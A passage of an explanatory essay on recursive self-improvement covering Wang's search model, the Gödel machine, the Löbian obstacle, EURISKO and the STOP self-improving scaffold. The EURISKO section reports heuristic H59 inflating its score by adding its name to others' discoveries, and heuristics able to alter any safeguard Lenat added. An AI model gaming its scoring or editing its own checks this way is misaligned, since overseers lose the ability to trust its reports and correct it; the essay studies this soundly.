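3. If the proposal has a better score, it becomes the current program and makes the next proposal. Otherwise the current program tries again.

This is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state. It is also recursive, because the current program does the improving and each replacement is meant to be better at finding good programs. But it wouldn't qualify as recursive self-improvement by Mahoney's standards, because the score comes from outside the program.

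The score of a program is the average number of steps the process needs to get from it to the target, so lower is better. Here is Wang's example with four programs, of which A is the target:

| Current program | Proposes A | Proposes B | Proposes C | Proposes D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| B | 75% | 0 | 25% | 0 | 1.33 |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.67 |
| D | 0 | 58% | 0 | 42% | 3.06 |

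B finds A three times in four, so it needs 4/3 steps on average. C chooses blindly, and if it had to go on until it hit A, it would take four steps. But C might propose B first, and B is a better searcher. Writing E for C's score,

E = 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4/3 + ½ × E,

which gives E = 8/3, or 2.67. Letting a better searcher take over cuts the average search by a third. D could never find A by itself, but it gets there by way of B.

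This is circular, because the scores depend on which proposals the process accepts, which in turn depends on the scores. Wang avoids the problem by working outwards from the target, A, as a route planner computes distances from a destination. Wang gives A a score of 0, then scores the program with the shortest expected route to A, then the next shortest, and so on. Wang proves that no program added later has a lower score than one added earlier, so the earlier scores stay correct.

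Wang then simulated sets of up to 2²⁰ programs, or about a million. The starting program proposed every program with equal probability, while each of the others could propose only 10 to 100 randomly chosen programs. The average number of steps to the target grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. All 100 runs on one of the largest sets reached the target. Blind guessing would have taken about a million steps on average.

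If real programs behaved like this, self-improvement would be extremely fast. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, far too many to search one at a time, but the base-2 logarithm of that number is only 1,000.

### Where the speed comes from

Much of it comes from the random links. In the simulation, each program can propose 55 others on average, so about 55 programs can propose the best one, about 55 times as many can propose one of those, and so on. Four such steps cover more than a million programs. Almost every program, however bad, is therefore only a few replacements away from the best one.

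In a contrasting case, a million programs are arranged in a line, with the best at one end, and each program can propose only its two neighbours. Even with perfect scores, a process that starts in the middle has to make half a million replacements to reach the best program. Half of its proposals go the wrong way, so it needs about a million steps, which is no faster than guessing, even though the search is as recursive as Wang's.

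Real program spaces probably resemble neither. Most small edits to a working program break it or make no important difference, and there is no reason to expect a short route from every bad program to the best one. A skilled programmer can make large changes that work, and these are somewhat like long-range links. But Wang's model takes all the links as given, so we can't use it to explain how a program would come to have good ones.

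The model also counts every step equally, although writing and testing a program can take anywhere from milliseconds to months. Because the set is finite and has a best member, every run ends there, so the model can't show whether improvement could continue indefinitely.

The most demanding assumption is that the process has a score showing exactly how far each program is from the target. Wang computed these scores for the whole set before the search began, and acknowledges that this takes longer than going through all the programs and picking the best one. With a million programs, it means processing nearly 60 million links to avoid a million guesses. In effect, the simulation measures how fast the process can reach the target once all the distances are known.

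Wang's result shows that recursive search could be very efficient if a test that takes little compute could measure how good a program is at leading to better programs, and if good programs were only a few replacements away. Wang left the first condition as an open problem, along with what happens when scores are noisy or biased. Wang suggested, among other things, giving each program a design task with a checkable result and scoring the program on that result.

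The later Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes in a survey, estimates a self-modifying coding agent's score from the combined performance of its descendants. This estimate doesn't require a map of the whole space, but it does require building and testing enough descendants to learn from. Wang mentions a stricter alternative, in which a program reasons about what it will do after a rewrite, including any later rewrites. The Gödel machine does this by searching for a proof.

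## The Gödel machine: a program that rewrites itself only when it has a proof

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that may change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is worth making. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine can rewrite even its evaluator, whereas the self-applied compiler could not change its optimising rules and Wang's search could not change its scores.

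### The parts

The *solver* does the machine's ordinary work, such as controlling a robot, and need not be good at it. The *searcher* runs alongside and looks for rewrites. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an interview with Steunebrink, who worked with Schmidhuber on building such a machine, describes a third part, the *scheduler*, which divides computing time between the other two. The searcher can modify all three.

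A utility function defines success. A typical one is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward that arrives at step t, T is the last step, and E is the average over the ways the environment might behave.

The searcher reasons from axioms stored in the program. They describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory and what it costs
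- the environment, perhaps only as a range of possible probabilities
- the utility function, and which inputs count as reward
- the program's own initial code
- the usual rules of logic, arithmetic and probability.

A program that contains a full description of itself may sound circular, but a quine already does this.

The searcher looks for proofs by running small programs called *proof techniques*. These can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to two earlier lines, so a bad proof technique can waste time but can't insert a false step. One instruction reads part of the memory and adds its contents to the proof as a time-stamped theorem. This lets the machine use its observations and find out what a program does by running it.

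A proof technique can also write a candidate rewrite. The search succeeds when the last line of the proof is the *target theorem*:

u(switch to the rewrite at time t₁) > u(don't switch at time t₁).

The machine waits until t₁ and then hands control to the rewrite. The theorem must refer to a specific time because the machine's state keeps changing while the searcher works.

A rewrite may replace the solver, the proof searcher, the axioms or even the utility function. Before changing its utility function, the machine must prove that the change is better according to the current one, so it can't switch to another merely because it is easy to satisfy. The only things a rewrite can't change are the hardware, its clock and the incoming data.

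### One rewrite, step by step

Schmidhuber mentions an environment where the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, and a solver that starts with a long, useless set-up phase. We can use invented numbers to illustrate what the machine would have to prove.

The machine runs for 1,000,000 steps. A press takes one step and earns a reward of 1, the only reward. The solver and searcher take alternate steps. The solver needs 400,000 steps of its own to set up, so it starts pressing at step 800,000 and has time for 100,000 presses.

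Early on, the searcher writes a candidate that erases the whole program and presses the lever at every step. Installing it takes 10 steps. The searcher tries t₁ = 12,000.

1. According to the hardware axioms, the new program would start pressing after step 12,010 and never stop. That makes 987,990 presses.
2. According to the reward axioms, the utility of switching is therefore 987,990.
3. If the machine doesn't switch, it will earn nothing before step 800,000 unless it finds another rewrite. The searcher's code shows that producing and checking another proof takes at least 50 steps. So the utility of not switching is at most 987,950.
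4. The first number is larger, which proves the target theorem. The machine switches.

In step 3 the machine only had to prove which option was better, so it could use an upper limit instead of working out what would happen if it waited. The new program has no searcher, so this machine will never improve itself again. Schmidhuber accepts this, noting that in some "uninteresting environments" a machine gets the most reward by becoming dumb.

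Now suppose that installation takes 200 steps instead of 10. Switching is worth 987,800, which is still almost ten times as much as the old plan, but it's below the limit of 987,950, so the proof fails. The machine would have to show that its searcher isn't about to find a rewrite that installs faster, which means predicting its own proof search. It could find out by continuing the search, but then it would be waiting instead of switching.

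### What the theorem guarantees

By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, then whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, the utility of switching then is higher than the utility of waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This is because a machine that doesn't switch goes on searching, so the utility of not switching already takes into account everything the searcher might find later. A small gain that ruled out a big one soon afterwards would be worse than waiting, so the machine couldn't prove that it was worth taking. The same goes for a rewrite that speeds up the solver but damages the searcher, since the lost improvements would count against it.

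The theorem is nearly a restatement of the target theorem. It doesn't guarantee that the new program is the best possible, or even the best that the axioms could justify, because a better one might take too long to find. Nor does it guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions no target theorem is provable. The axioms can also be consistent but false. If they imply that pressing a lever brings reward when it doesn't, the machine may prove that it should press the lever for the rest of its lifetime.

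Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking what programs compute, which might suggest that very few rewrites are provable. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited lifetime will meet only a limited number of events. This is a fair answer to the claim that proof is impossible in principle, but a finite check can still take far too long.

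*Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, Schmidhuber's conference version of the design, offers a more general defence, that if nobody can prove a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But people improve programs all the time without proving anything. The developers who made Clang faster timed it before and after their changes. Timing can't show that a change is the best choice for the rest of a machine's lifetime, but it is often good enough to act on. Some later self-modifying agents use tests instead of proofs. Schmidhuber's own earlier learning programs also used tests, periodically undoing any self-modifications that had not led to faster reward.

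### The cost of finding a proof

The initial searcher tries every proof technique, giving each a share of the time equal to its probability. Longer techniques get smaller shares. If the language has 50 instructions and all are equally likely, a particular 20-instruction technique has a probability of 1 in 50²⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁴. Even if this technique needs only one step to produce its proof, the searcher will take around 10³⁴ steps to reach it. At a trillion steps a second, that is about 300 trillion years.

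Schmidhuber proves that this search has the optimal order of complexity, which means that as problems get harder, it is slower than the best proof technique by at most a constant factor. In the example, that factor is 10³⁴.

Schmidhuber knew that such constants matter. In the paper, he criticises earlier theoretical problem solvers, including those of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, for hidden slowdowns that are typically far larger than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could in principle remove its own slowdown by rewriting its searcher, but it has to find the first such rewrite with the slow searcher.

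One remedy is to start the machine with many useful theorems as extra axioms, so it doesn't have to derive them. The paper ends with the question of which theorems to include. A better automated prover would also help.

How much a Gödel machine must assume about its environment depends on the rewrite. If a rewrite gives the same outputs in less time, like a compiler optimisation, the proof may need only the hardware axioms and the code. If a rewrite is supposed to make a robot better at finding fuel, the proof also needs assumptions about where fuel tends to be. Assumptions strong enough to prove this may be false. For many useful changes to complex programs, the only evidence that they help comes from trying them.

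### An attempt to build one

When Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tried to implement the design, they found that parts of it needed more work. The original utility function adds up rewards over future time steps, but it was unclear how a program should represent that future. They represented it with a *continuation*, a description of the instructions the program will execute next. They also made explicit that the present machine's utility function evaluates the proposed future machine. If the proposed machine's own function were used, a rewrite could be approved just because it changed the function.

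They argued that adding a searcher to an existing program is harmless at first. If the searcher uses half the computing time, a computer twice as fast makes up for the loss. But they warned that a machine with a badly chosen utility function would tend to rewrite itself into a poor program.

By October 2013 Steunebrink considered one technical problem solved: how to let a running program inspect and change itself at any time. Steunebrink's system, Sleight, consists of a compiler and a virtual machine (a program that simulates a computer). Sleight divides all work into tiny blocks, and a program can stop between any two of them to look at its own code and variables. On an average desktop computer, it gets about 50 million chances to do this each second. A program can easily cripple itself this way, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

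A program can change its own memory by reading it. For example, if it looks up which instruction it is executing, it will be executing a different one by the time it has the answer. Sleight normally pauses a process while another part of the program inspects it. Schmidhuber's design first checks whether reading a piece of memory would alter it, and if so, doesn't turn the contents into a theorem.

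The proofs were still missing. Steunebrink was working on how to describe Sleight's rules of operation inside a program running on Sleight. It was unclear how well existing provers would work, because they would be reasoning about running code that had limited resources and contained the prover itself. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that starting up a Gödel machine and waiting for it to become superintelligent probably wouldn't work. AI systems might need to be taught, tested and corrected as they grow, as children are. Steunebrink was also working on a different kind of architecture as a hedge.

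### The Löbian obstacle

Steunebrink mentioned another possible hurdle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described earlier that year for an agent that builds a successor. The same issue comes up when a program rewrites itself.

1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a faster successor that uses the same system T and follows the same rule.
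3. It can't foresee everything the successor will do. If it could, it would hardly need the successor. It knows only that the successor will have proved each of its actions safe in T.
4. To conclude that those actions really will be safe, it needs to know that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe.
5. The agent's own proofs are in T, so T has to prove this about itself. In general it can't.

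The last step follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It says that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T can prove P. So the agent can trust its successor's future proof that an action is safe only if the agent can already prove that the action is safe.

The theorem applies to any system with a modest amount of arithmetic, and its proof uses the same kind of self-reference as a quine. Suppose T proves □P → P.

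1. There is a sentence S that is equivalent, in T, to □S → P. In words, S says "if T proves me, then P".
2. If T proves S, it also proves □S → P. It can confirm that it has proved S, which gives □S, and so it proves P. T can follow this reasoning too, so it proves □S → □P.
3. Together with □P → P, this means that T proves □S → P.
4. But that is what S says, so T proves S.
5. Therefore T proves □S, and by line 3 it proves P.

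If P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then a system that can prove that it will never prove 0 = 1 can also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

Despite the obstacle, the agent can still check a specific proof. If the successor sends a proof that opening a valve is safe, the agent can check each line and accept the conclusion. But it can't approve all the successor's future proofs in advance.

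### Ways round it

The simplest option is to keep a fixed checker. Every successor has to submit its proofs to the same checker, or follow the same rule about when to act. The agent approves a successor because it obeys the rule, without proving that the rule leads to good results. This may be adequate if the system's designers trust the rule, but no successor can then justify improving it, so the evaluator becomes a fixed part of the system.

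Alternatively, the agent can use a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and define T₂, T₃ and so on in the same way. An agent that uses T₁ can trust a successor that uses T₀, but that successor can trust only one that uses a still weaker system. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a chain of 100 successors in this way, using T₉₉ down to T₀.

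Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave partial solutions that avoid this decline. In one, the system includes a number κ without specifying its value. If the successor proves something about κ steps, the agent accepts the same thing about κ − 1 steps. The successor can do the same with its own successor, using the same axioms, because κ never needs a definite value that would run down to zero. However, this works only for goals that can be stated in terms of a limited number of steps.

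Another option is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would keep their properties as they change. Demski and colleagues sketch such results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

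Such results need assumptions about how well an agent knows its own future choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes one of these assumptions. If the agent can be wrong by ε about the value of its best future choices, this adds at most ε to the apparent benefit of modifying itself. That added benefit disappears only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, for all available self-modifications.

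Small risks also add up. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of doing serious damage, a program that rewrites itself 300 times has only about a 5% chance of avoiding serious damage. A program that relies on probabilities must therefore keep the risk of each rewrite very low or make few rewrites.

### How far the obstacle applies to Schmidhuber's machine

Schmidhuber argues that any proof of a target theorem automatically shows that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. He is right about what the proof has to establish, but Löb's theorem makes it harder for such a proof to exist.

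Schmidhuber's example of an easy rewrite makes one subroutine of the searcher twice as fast, which seems obviously worth a few steps of the machine's life. The main benefit of a faster searcher is that it finds useful rewrites sooner. To prove that this is a benefit, the machine has to show that the rewrites it will approve are useful. The natural argument is that it will have proved them useful, but this requires the machine to prove from its axioms that whatever those axioms prove is true, which is where the obstacle applies.

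The machine might also be able to justify the change if the rewrite keeps the searcher's timetable the same and gives the saved steps to the solver. It will then find roughly the same rewrites at the same times whether or not it switches, so it mostly has to prove that the solver gets more reward when it has more time. Proving that doesn't require the machine to assume its future proofs are correct.

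The obstacle does not affect the lever-pressing rewrite, because the new program never proves anything and the machine can calculate everything that program will do. It also does not affect any other rewrite whose consequences the machine can calculate directly. The obstacle arises when a rewrite's value depends on what the new searcher will later prove, and these are the rewrites that would make the improvement recursive.

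## EURISKO: rules that rewrite rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed EURISKO from the late 1970s to the early 1980s. Unlike a Gödel machine, which needs a proof before it changes its own code, EURISKO changed its rules first and then tracked how well the new ones worked. Some of its rules created and altered other rules, including one another. So EURISKO could improve the part of itself that made improvements, which the self-applied compiler could not do.

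### Short definitions

EURISKO grew out of AM, a mathematics program that Lenat completed in 1976. AM began with about 100 simple concepts and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for inventing new concepts and judging which were interesting, but it had no assigned theorem to prove.

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces how AM reached its best-known results. One heuristic was to define a new concept whenever some, but not all, examples of one concept were also examples of another. Some factorisations of numbers are pairs, so AM collected those and examined the numbers they came from, which led it to the primes. Another heuristic was to try an operation on an interesting subset of its usual inputs. AM tried adding only primes, found the even numbers among the results, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

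AM stored the definition of each concept as a short Lisp program. The definition of a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. AM replaced "set" with "list" and got the definition of a list of lists, which is another sensible concept. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) attributes AM's success to this match between Lisp and mathematics. Lisp can express many mathematical ideas in a line or two, so a small edit to one idea often produces another.

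Length matters because the number of possible expressions grows quickly with it. With a vocabulary of 20 words, there are 8,000 expressions of three words and about 10 trillion of ten words. As AM built new concepts out of earlier ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and fewer of its edits produced anything useful.

### A heuristic as a record

Lenat thought AM needed new heuristics for the new areas it had reached, so he made heuristics another subject for the program to explore. Lenat and Brown report in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this was much harder than he had expected. At first, each heuristic consisted of two blocks of Lisp, one for when to use it and one for what to do. Many of these blocks were more than a page long, and the edits that had worked on mathematical definitions almost always ruined them.

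Over about six years, Lenat divided the blocks of code into dozens of labelled slots, each with a narrow purpose. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits to heuristics began to produce useful ones.

EURISKO stored a heuristic in the same format as a prime number or a spaceship. Each record had a Worth score from 0 to 1,000 that changed with experience. The energy gun, a weapon in a war game, started at 500 and fell to 100 after simulated battles in which ships with enough armour were immune to it.

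Here is one of EURISKO's heuristics, slightly reworded:

> If f can often stand in for g, and f uses fewer resources, replace g with f wherever possible.

In Lisp, EQUAL checks whether two things have the same contents. EQ checks only whether they are the same object in memory, which is quicker. EURISKO compared examples of both and conjectured, correctly, that whatever passes EQ also passes EQUAL. It then put them in place of f and g to make a narrower heuristic:

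> If EQ will do instead of EQUAL, use EQ to save time.

EURISKO also tried this replacement in its own code. Most of the changes caused bugs, because two separate copies of the same list pass EQUAL but fail EQ. A few improved the code.

EURISKO could also learn from a bad edit. Each heuristic had a quick test of whether it might be relevant to a task and another test of whether it really was. Lenat describes what happened to a heuristic called H12:

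1. H12 had often succeeded. According to another heuristic, anything that often succeeds is worth generalising, so EURISKO added "generalise H12" to its list of tasks.
2. The quick test in H12 joined its conditions with AND. A third heuristic replaced AND with OR, which produced a new version, H12′.
3. H12′ passed the quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before. The quick test took about as long as ever, so the edit had gained nothing.
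4. EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Another was never to generalise the quick test at all.
5. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the ban on replacing AND with OR, and a variant of the ban on generalising the quick test.

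This is recursive self-improvement, because EURISKO became slightly better at editing heuristics, though only by avoiding a few bad edits.

### Two tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than 100 pages. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to those most human players chose.

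EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these differences into design heuristics, which then guided further changes. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes to simulate, and the whole process took 1,300 hours of computing.

The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the opponent started with twenty ships, sank about fifteen of EURISKO's in the first exchange of fire and lost five. After five exchanges the opponent had none left. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982. According to the LessWrong page on EURISKO by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, the organisers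 then told Lenat they would cancel the tournament if he entered again, and he agreed not to.

Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, such as from 370 people to 100. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat acknowledges that most of these discoveries were about the game's rules, not real fleets.

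The 1982 win is better evidence of recursive improvement than the first, because an improvement EURISKO had made to its own heuristics carried over to a new problem. While working on the 1981 fleet, EURISKO had found a general heuristic that the best designs are nearly, but not quite, extreme. The new rules made many of its old designs illegal or useless, but this heuristic still worked, and it quickly led to a ship with almost no defences that played a key part in the 1982 fleet. However, Lenat reports no run without the heuristic, so we can't tell how much it helped.

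Lenat reports that animals in a simulation of evolution hardly improved when mutations were random, but improved quickly when EURISKO's heuristics guided the mutations. If two changes had occurred together in successful animals, a heuristic made them more likely to occur together again. One animal gained thicker fur, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation.

Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the tournament win and EURISKO with 40%. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he looked through the results, deleted heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He was therefore part of the evaluator, along with the battle simulator. Lenat thought neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone. But the runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, so another entrant had apparently come close to the same design without EURISKO.

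### The rule that claimed credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat couldn't see what it had done to earn that score. He watched it and found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture with a high score, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

EURISKO's scoring system gave credit to any heuristic whose name was on a good conjecture. Adding a name is much easier than making a discovery, so H59 could earn credit this way without any plan to deceive. Lenat found this kind of behavior particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the program where they couldn't modify it.

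Unlike a Gödel machine, EURISKO had no proof requirement to block such changes, so part of its evaluator had to stay fixed.

Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should delete them. This heuristic was one of the first EURISKO deleted, which solved the problem.

### Where the gains ran out

EURISKO also spent about 500 hours on mathematics. It started with about 200 concepts, examined another 1,000, and rated 200 of the new ones interesting. People who inspected those 200 agreed. Eleven of them were valuable new heuristics. One was that if a program will need the inverse of an operation even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute the inverse. None of the eleven was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

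This would have led to accelerating growth only if the first eleven heuristics had made the next eleven come sooner. Lenat published totals rather than a count for each round, so we can't calculate how quickly the gains fell. The evidence that they did fall comes from his later paper with Edward Feigenbaum, *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), which says that AM and EURISKO were ultimately "doomed" and puts both on the nearly flat part of the learning curve.

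Testing a heuristic also took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the heuristic might have to produce a dozen concepts before EURISKO could evaluate it. Testing a heuristic that makes other heuristics could take even longer. Lenat also originally represented EURISKO's main loop as editable data so that the program could improve it, but every such change caused bugs.

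### Competing explanations

In 1983 Lenat thought the main difficulty was representation. The slots had to suit the subject, or edits would produce nonsense, so EURISKO needed to keep inventing new types of slot as it learned. It was inventing about one for every seven new heuristics.

By 1987 Lenat had come to think that EURISKO's methods were probably adequate but that it had started with too little knowledge. It lacked what he called "consensus reality", the facts that everybody takes for granted, such as that water flows downhill. Lenat and Feigenbaum compare the two programs to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees.

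Haase, who reimplemented parts of AM and EURISKO, gives a more specific explanation for AM. A discovery program can keep going only if it can build further concepts from the ones it finds. AM got from sets to numbers with a heuristic called CANONIZE, which replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, T. Any list of three items became T T T, which could serve as the number three. Lenat himself recognised these lists as numbers and named them. CANONIZE worked by detecting simple changes to the structure of lists. Its output had no structure left for it to work on, and AM used it only once.

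Each explanation is plausible, but none has been properly tested. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why it succeeded and then failed.

In 2008 Yudkowsky called EURISKO perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI yet built, and asked why it hadn't taken off. He answered that each improvement led to too few further improvements. EURISKO's edits were either blind or made by simple procedures, and it lacked "insight", by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people go straight to the promising possibilities.

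The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating fast takeoff with him, replied that anyone so impressed by EURISKO should take seriously its builder's explanation that programs learn slowly because they know so little. If the builder was right, architecture matters less than people think, and a program is less likely to leap ahead by redesigning its own.

Yudkowsky and Lenat both thought that EURISKO lacked knowledge, but Lenat wanted people to type it in, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a program that could generate it. Lenat's explanation is weaker evidence against fast takeoff than Hanson's use of it might suggest. In his view, a program that knows more learns faster, so one that started with enough knowledge would learn faster and faster. Lenat and Feigenbaum left open whether discovery would speed up or slow down once a program had passed the limits of human knowledge.

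Lenat tried to supply the missing knowledge with Cyc, a huge database of common sense. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), he reported half a million entries and planned for a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. He expected Cyc to then learn mostly by itself and from text, and half-jokingly gave the date as 1 September 1994. Cyc grew to millions of entries but never reached that point. This is evidence against entering the knowledge by hand, but it doesn't show that EURISKO could have managed without that knowledge. Language models later got much of this kind of knowledge from text.

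### The recovered code

For decades nobody else could check Lenat's claims, because he kept EURISKO's code private and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, three months after his death, White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files had been found in SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford files. They had been password-protected while Lenat was alive. Another programmer, seveno4, then got EURISKO running with almost no changes.

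The *EURISKO* code page by seveno4 explains how to run the program but reports no results, and nobody appears to have published a test of the original claims. The recovered version may also differ from the version that ran on Xerox machines and won the tournaments.

A good example of such a test involves an even older program, the Logic Theorist, which proved mathematical theorems in the 1950s. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) describes a reconstruction in which more than 99% of the code is original. The reconstruction proved 16 of the 23 theorems attempted, which fits the historical record.

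EURISKO would need a longer experiment because Lenat intervened so often. Somebody could run it on mathematics for 500 hours without deleting or rewarding any heuristics, and count the useful new heuristics it produced in each 50-hour period. Comparing this with a second run, in which EURISKO could edit concepts but not heuristics, would show how much the recursion contributed.

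## STOP: a short improver that asks a language model to improve it

By 2023, a language model could supply much of the knowledge that EURISKO lacked. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a program of about twenty lines that prompts a language model to improve other programs. They then gave the program its own source code to improve.

STOP is now dated. Its main model, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, is several generations old, and later agents edit whole codebases instead of one short function. But apart from the model, STOP is small enough to understand completely.

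### The seed improver

The starting program is a scaffold, meaning the ordinary code and prompts around a language model. In outline:

```
improve(solution, score, model):
    request = "Improve this program: " + solution
            + "This function will score it: " + source code of score
    candidates = several answers from model to request
    return the candidate with the highest score
```

The request also includes instructions to be creative and to propose an idea before implementing it. The answers differ because the model chooses words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

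The original program is not among the candidates. If every answer is worse than the original, the improver returns the least bad one.

### Scoring an improver

A utility, u, gives a program a score. For a sorting program, it might be the share of lists that the program sorts correctly within a time limit. An improver I takes a utility, a solution s and a language model L, and produces a new solution:

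s′ = I(u, s, L).

The meta-utility, û, scores the improver itself. It is the average score of the solutions that the improver produces on a set D of ordinary, or downstream, tasks:

û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over the tasks (u, s) in D.

If an improver's solutions to three tasks score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, its meta-utility is 0.7.

An improver is a program, and û scores it, so improving an improver is just another task. That gives the recursion

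I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

The first round goes like this:

1. The seed improver, I₀, puts its own source code into the request, with a description of û.
2. The model writes several new improvers.
3. Each new improver tries the downstream tasks, calling the same model as it works. The average score of its solutions is its û.
4. I₀ returns the new improver with the highest û. This is I₁, which then does the same to itself.

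The formula uses I_{t−1} twice, as the program that runs and as its input, much as mix(mix, mix) used mix. But a specialiser has to preserve what a program does, whereas a rewritten improver may search in an entirely different way.

STOP never changes the language model L, the tasks, the meta-utility or the limits on how often an improver may call the model. Zelikman and colleagues therefore say that it isn't full recursive self-improvement. It is still recursive in the sense that the code making the improvements can get better at making them.

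The meta-utility tests this only indirectly, since an improver that is good at the downstream tasks may be poor at rewriting improvers. A more direct test uses a biased coin. If it lands heads, the improver is applied to a downstream task and the test ends. If it lands tails, the improver is applied to itself, and another toss decides what to do with the result. Improvers that lead to good improvers therefore score higher. If heads comes up a quarter of the time, the test uses four applications on average. The paper defines this test for a slightly different kind of program, but its experiments used û, which takes less computation.

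### The task

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, labelled "even" or "odd" according to the number of 1s in a hidden set of positions. If the hidden positions are 1, 4 and 7, the string 1001000001 has two 1s there, so its label is "even". A solution gets 100 labelled strings, with about 5% of the labels wrong, and has to label 20 new ones, where guessing would score 50%.

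Computer scientists believe the puzzle is intractable for long strings, but with ten bits there are only 1,024 possible rules, so a program can try them all. The right rule will match about 95 of the 100 labels, while a wrong one will match about 50.

Each round took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls, according to the paper. That figure agrees with the limits in a version of the meta-utility printed there. An improver can score up to 25 candidates, and each scoring uses five copies of the task with up to 25 model answers per copy, which gives a maximum of 25 × 5 × 25 = 3,125 answers.

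### Better with GPT-4, worse with weaker models

With GPT-4, the seed improver scored 61%. Over five independent runs, the average score on new instances of the puzzle rose in each of the first three rounds, although scores in individual runs sometimes fell.

With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, the seed scored 65%, but the average score then fell. Only 12% of the 25 runs gained at least 3%. In the later version of the paper, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2024) also tried Mixtral, an open-weight model. Its average fell too, but more gradually, because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

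So the initial score didn't predict whether the loop would raise or lower the score. GPT-4 started lower mainly because it more often wrote ambitious solutions that ran out of time, such as training a neural network for a thousand passes over the data.

### Why the same loop can go either way

Suppose an improver scores 60. A good rewrite scores 64, a bad one scores 55, and the improver picks the best of five.

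If a quarter of the model's rewrites are good, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the five is, and the average score after a round is 61.9. With the same loop but only one good rewrite in twenty, that chance is 23%, and the average falls to 57.0. The break-even point is about 15% good rewrites.

Recursion adds to the difference, because an improver damaged in one round also runs the next. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed strategies that did little harm to a short solution but ruined the improver, such as randomly replacing text in a few lines. If each line has a 2% chance of breaking, a 10-line solution survives 82% of the time and a 50-line improver only 36%. In other runs, GPT-3.5's loop settled on an improver that returned its input unchanged, which ended progress.

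An obvious remedy is to include the old version among the candidates. This prevents any decline if the scores are exact, but they usually aren't. Suppose four rewrites are each 1 point worse than the current version, and a test has a typical error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one rewrite looks better. With a new test every round, the program will lose about 18 points in twenty rounds while recording about 18 improvements.

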